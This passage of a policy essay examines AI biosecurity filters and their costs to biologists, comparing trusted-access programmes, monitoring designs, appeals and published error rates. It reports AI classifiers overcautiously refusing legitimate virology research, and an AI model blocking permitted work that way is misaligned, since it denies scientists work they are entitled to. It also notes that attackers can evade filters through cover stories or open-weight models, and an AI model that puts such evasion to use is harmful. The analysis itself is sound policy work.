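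The company was also comparing the broad filter with a delayed release, and biologists would have had no help from Fable 5 during a delay either. The filter therefore left them hardly worse off than a delay would have, and it let everyone else use the model sooner. Part of the quarrel in June probably arose because some people compared the filter with a delay and others compared it with an unfiltered Fable 5, which would have helped biologists much more.

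That defence became much weaker in August, when Anthropic had a more precise classifier. Anthropic has to justify its continuing block on professional virology, toxicology and molecular design by the danger of the work itself.

### The biologists' case against it

In Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (14 June 2026), the anonymous biologist who feared that future models would refuse anyone with a history of interest in biology also argued that all technology is dual-use. The biologist said Anthropic should therefore have to show that AI has a much worse balance of harm and benefit than gene synthesis, gene editing or a search engine.

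This standard is too high, because screening can be worthwhile even if AI is no more dangerous than gene synthesis, which suppliers also screen. But it is fair to ask for evidence, because Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5 could give an attacker help not available elsewhere comes from the company's own assessments.

The biologist also argued that experiments, rather than thinking, slow biology down. Cells take time to grow and clinical trials take years, however quickly an AI system produces ideas. If so, AI adds little to the danger, but it also adds little to legitimate research, so blocking it would do little harm. Because this argument lowers both m and L, it can't show that the filter is too strict.

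AI may also reduce the number of experiments. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 targets and had outside laboratories test them. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. At that rate, a scientist would have to test about two designs to find one that works, instead of seven to ten, though each experiment would take as long as before. An attacker might benefit in the same way, depending on the task.

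The biologist also complained that BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic test of biological ability, contained "comically sloppy" errors, such as the wrong species and misidentified contamination, and thought this should make readers doubt the company's claims about risk. The errors are a good reason to want outside checks, but they don't show that Anthropic exaggerates the risk. If a test's answer key is wrong, a model's correct answers will often be marked wrong, and its score will understate its ability.

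The essay's political prediction has held up better. Anthropic's chief executive had called for regulation and the government had responded with export controls, so the biologist expected warnings about biology to lead to restrictions on biologists. The government has since helped design Anthropic's access programme for life scientists, which was at first open only to American organisations. But the programme loosens restrictions the company had already imposed, so it also partly addresses the complaint.

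### What screening buys

If AI barely helps people do dangerous laboratory work, screening prevents little harm. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

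This is the most relevant kind of evidence because it measures what people managed to do, and it suggests that m was low for untrained attackers in 2025. But a trial of 153 people could easily miss a modest benefit. It also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills a novice lacks.

The models have improved a great deal since the trial. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that biological ability is rising across successive generations of models, even when refusals count as failures. Anthropic judged, though, that Mythos 5.1 still fell short of the next risk tier in its safety policy. These findings make the trial a poor guide to current risk, but they don't show what a new trial would find, because they measure the models' abilities rather than what a novice can do with them at a laboratory bench.

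Ordinary models are also catching up with restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a 24-hour protein-design test, the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the danger depends on abilities like these, screening only one of the two models makes little sense.

An attacker whom Claude refuses can also try another model. The best open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, while the strictest closed model refused almost all of them. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability. It concludes that even the strongest filters offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

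Filters on closed models can deny attackers only the capabilities that open models don't yet have. If a filter catches 80% of attackers, but three-quarters of those it catches can get equally good help elsewhere, it keeps that help from only 20% of attackers. A four-month delay before open models catch up could still be useful if governments spend it preparing. An attacker with an open-weight model may still have to get an order past a DNA supplier's checks.

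Open-weight models also lower L, because scientists can use them when Claude refuses. But they probably lower s by more, because a determined attacker will try several models, while a scientist may have to use the ones her university has approved.

### Narrower classifiers

A more accurate classifier can reduce the burden without giving up any protection. The August retraining seems to have done this for everyday questions, though not for professional research.

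Further improvement looks possible. The harmless questions that strict models refused in SecureBio's test were mostly closely related to dangerous topics. SecureBio infers that the models were drawing the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions in the wrong place, rather than refusing biology in general, and that defining the boundary more clearly would help.

A company can also reduce the number of flags by changing its rule. Anthropic described the 60% improvement in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards as a cut in false positives, but part of it came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities. Flags on those requests weren't false positives under the old rule, because the company meant to catch them. Allowing vulnerability searches may well be right, since defenders need them, but attackers get the same help. Counting the change as a reduction in false positives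 hides the fact that it also weakened protection.

As long as the rule covers dual-use virology, better accuracy will only make the system block the virologist's question about vaccine strains more consistently.

### Review that considers the biology

In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the virologist in Taiwan blamed the words "virus" and "replication" when a question about acidity in infected cells was blocked. A reviewer that understood the question might well have allowed it, because it was about a change in the cell and not about how to alter the virus.

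Another AI model could do this review, but only if it judges hazards well. Grok 4.6 did so fairly well in LatchBio's tests. Telling GPT-5.5 to look for biosecurity concerns mostly made it more likely to treat legitimate work as suspect.

The review also takes time, which was the diabetes researcher's complaint about OpenAI's extra checks. A company could limit the delay by reviewing only the questions that a fast classifier flags. If the classifier flags 2% of questions and each review takes 20 seconds, the average delay is 0.4 seconds. A virologist with half of her questions flagged would wait an average of ten seconds per question, which is still quicker than rewording them.

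This could also improve protection, because a model that reads the attached files can find hazards that the user's wording doesn't reveal. But an attacker could persuade it with a cover story. To limit that risk, the reviewer should release a question only when its content is harmless, and ignore any explanation it can't check. That would help the virologist who asked about acidity, but not the one who asked about vaccine strains.

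### Trusted access

A company can help that second virologist only if it finds out who she is. Under trusted access, it checks users and then gives them a model with looser restrictions in their field. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have such programmes.

| Programme | What members get | Who can apply | Main limits in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Life scientists at organisations that pass vetting | Organisations must pass vetting; 30-day storage for Mythos by default |
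| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity safeguards | Security teams | Eligible customers with no-storage terms can keep them for now |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's main models for biology | Organisations | Approved purposes only |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research | Eligible institutions | Research preview with few places |

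Anthropic enrolled its first life-science participants in August. On 1 September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more, including some abroad. By November, life scientists could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does not list the countries that qualify.

Small laboratories should be able to afford Mythos 5.2, which starts at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), less than Fable 5.1 cost at launch. But a university with strict data rules might have to wait, because the temporary exemption from 30-day storage covers only customers in the cybersecurity programme.

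OpenAI attaches many conditions to access, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The organisation should have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who monitors their use of the programme. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and most organisations must cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms.

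OpenAI's *Request access* sets similar conditions for the company's more capable model and adds a government identity check for the applicant. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another route for vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

These conditions add some protection. If the FBI was right that an American army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters in 2001, checking credentials would not have stopped the sender, but monitoring inside the institution might have had a better chance. They also mean that a scientist who joins to escape one observer will be watched by another, who works for her employer.

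Limiting trusted access to approved purposes could discourage some of the exploratory questions it ought to encourage. The acceptable purposes are broad and include vaccine development and laboratory research, but an organisation can use the programme only for work described in its application. Scientists often use AI to explore new directions, and a virologist who follows an odd idea into another field may wonder whether her question is still covered.

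### Would registering deter the people it is meant to help?

Registration links a scientist's name, employer and field to every sensitive question she asks. If scientists avoid such questions because they fear being identified, registration could worsen the chilling effect it is meant to reduce.

In Schauer's calculation, registration makes an inquiry less likely but more burdensome. Suppose an unregistered virologist thinks each sensitive question has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an inquiry that would take 300 hours of her time. Her expected loss is 18 minutes per question. After she registers, the company knows that she works on vaccines, so the chance might fall to one in 10,000. But an inquiry would now involve her employer and might take 1,000 hours. Her expected loss is then six minutes per question, and she should ask more. If registration lowered the chance only to one in 2,000,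 her expected loss would rise to 30 minutes and she should ask less.

The American pathogen laws suggest that most scientists will accept being identified if they get something in return. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew under those laws, though generous funding helped. The complaints about OpenAI suggest the same, since nobody in the forum thread objected to giving a name. The immunology student proposed a yearly check with a background search, proof of working in biology and a review of publications. But people who fear being identified would be less likely to post there, so the thread isn't evidence that they are rare.

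The wording of the agreements may matter more than registration itself. OpenAI treats false or misleading information on the form, or failure to report changes, as a material breach. Most scientists of Chinese origin who wanted to avoid federal grants said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. The organisation signs OpenAI's contract, but a scientist who supplied a wrong detail might still expect trouble. A company could remove much of that worry by promising a chance to correct honest errors.

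Scientists who don't register could also be worse off, because a company with a programme for experts can more easily justify a strict filter for everyone else. SecureBio's scoring already assumes that verified researchers can get answers to dual-use questions another way. That reasoning fails if most virologists can't register.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

The objection that trusted access shuts people out is stronger, because this is already happening. The virologist in Taiwan and the immunology student in the United States failed to get access. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, another user reported that OpenAI's programme seemed to be available only in the United States, or hard for individuals to join. OpenAI's application terms include no country limit, so the obstacle may have been the requirement to apply as an organisation.

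OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but it offers less restricted services only to select institutions that have agreements with it.

Free credits don't solve the problem either. Any researcher can apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but when the company expanded its support for scientists in August, it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus models.

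Verifying individuals would be cheap. Checking a DNA customer's public record by hand cost about $14 in Acelas and colleagues' experiment, so checking 100,000 scientists once a year would cost about $1.4 million. Establishing that they are harmless would be harder, because a publication record shows only that someone is a scientist. Some honest scientists have also published very little, and an individual has no employer to watch for misuse or to answer for her.

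A company could reduce that risk by giving individuals less access than it gives institutions. SecureBio classifies 249 of its prompts as ones that models should refuse for everyone, including verified experts. A scientist who passed an individual check could get answers only to the less dangerous, dual-use kind. She would still lack the most capable models but could do much more of her ordinary work.

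A company could also approve a project instead of a person. When Anthropic invited applications for grants to study rare diseases, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. A small laboratory could qualify with one well-described study, without the security staff that OpenAI's terms require. The exemption would end with the project, so the company would not have to trust the laboratory indefinitely.

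A funder or national academy could vouch for scientists in poorer countries whose universities can't afford an enterprise contract. This would not help in countries where the company refuses to operate. An honest virologist there is excluded no matter what she can prove, and the case for excluding her depends on how much the company trusts her government.

### Keeping the data with the customer

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's new system for keeping monitoring data with the customer, addresses a different fear, that a stranger at an AI company will read a scientist's unpublished work. The customer can hold the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider will charge for storage.

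The design suits some institutions better than others. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were a self-selected group of large buyers. Hospitals and drug companies share some of the banks' concerns, and a customer that handles drug-safety reports already has staff cleared to read them. A university may have no such staff, and a scientist with a personal account gets no benefit.

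Customers can't opt out of monitoring. They must still store data that Anthropic's systems can examine, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Alerts go to the customer's own reviewers, so how much the virologist fears the system depends largely on who those reviewers are. A biosafety officer who knows her project could clear up a mistaken alert in minutes, but a head of department might hold it against her when her contract comes up for renewal. Universities could reduce the chilling effect by choosing the reviewer carefully and telling staff who it is.

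How much protection is lost depends on whether the customer is honest. An honest employer has good reason to act if an employee misuses the model or someone steals a password. But in the five biology cases that Anthropic reported in September, part of the suspicion fell on the institutions. An alert to a laboratory that secretly works on weapons would only warn it. Sending alerts to customers therefore makes sense when the AI company has already checked them, which again favours large, well-known organisations.

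### Notices, appeals and published error rates

The remedy that gives up the least protection may be to tell scientists what a flag means. A fallback notice could explain that the question fell into a restricted subject, that a fallback alone never counts towards a warning or a ban, and that Anthropic will delete the text by a stated date. Anthropic would first have to adopt those rules, since its current pages are unclear on this point. Even then, if Penney is right, some scientists would wait for their colleagues to try it first.

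Such a promise would do little to weaken protection if it covered only single fallbacks. The company could still investigate a user who sent hundreds of variations of one dangerous request. It should not reveal which wording triggers the filter, because that would help such a user most. The notice would also have to be short, since a long account of storage and human review might alarm scientists who had never thought about either.

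Letting users appeal blocked questions, as Anthropic already does for warnings and bans, would help people whom a notice can't reassure. Suppose 1,000 scientists a week appealed and each case took about 16 minutes, as long as checking a customer who orders DNA. Reviewing the appeals would take six or seven full-time staff, which a large AI company could easily afford. An answer two days late is not much use, so a successful appeal should also exempt similar questions for the rest of the project. Attackers could appeal too, but they would have to supply a name and a purpose that someone could check.

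Published error rates would let scientists and outside critics judge whether these measures were working. The most useful figure would be the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, reported separately for fields such as virology and toxicology. Publishing that figure would give attackers little help, but publishing the share of dangerous requests that get through is riskier because it could direct them to the weakest model. SecureBio already publishes refusal scores for many models, but it gives the prompts only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers.

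The figures would need regular updates. During the three months in which SecureBio finished its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on dangerous and dual-use prompts, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more lenient, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A scientist who had given up on one of these models in the spring would have had to try it again to find out whether the filter that stopped her was still there.
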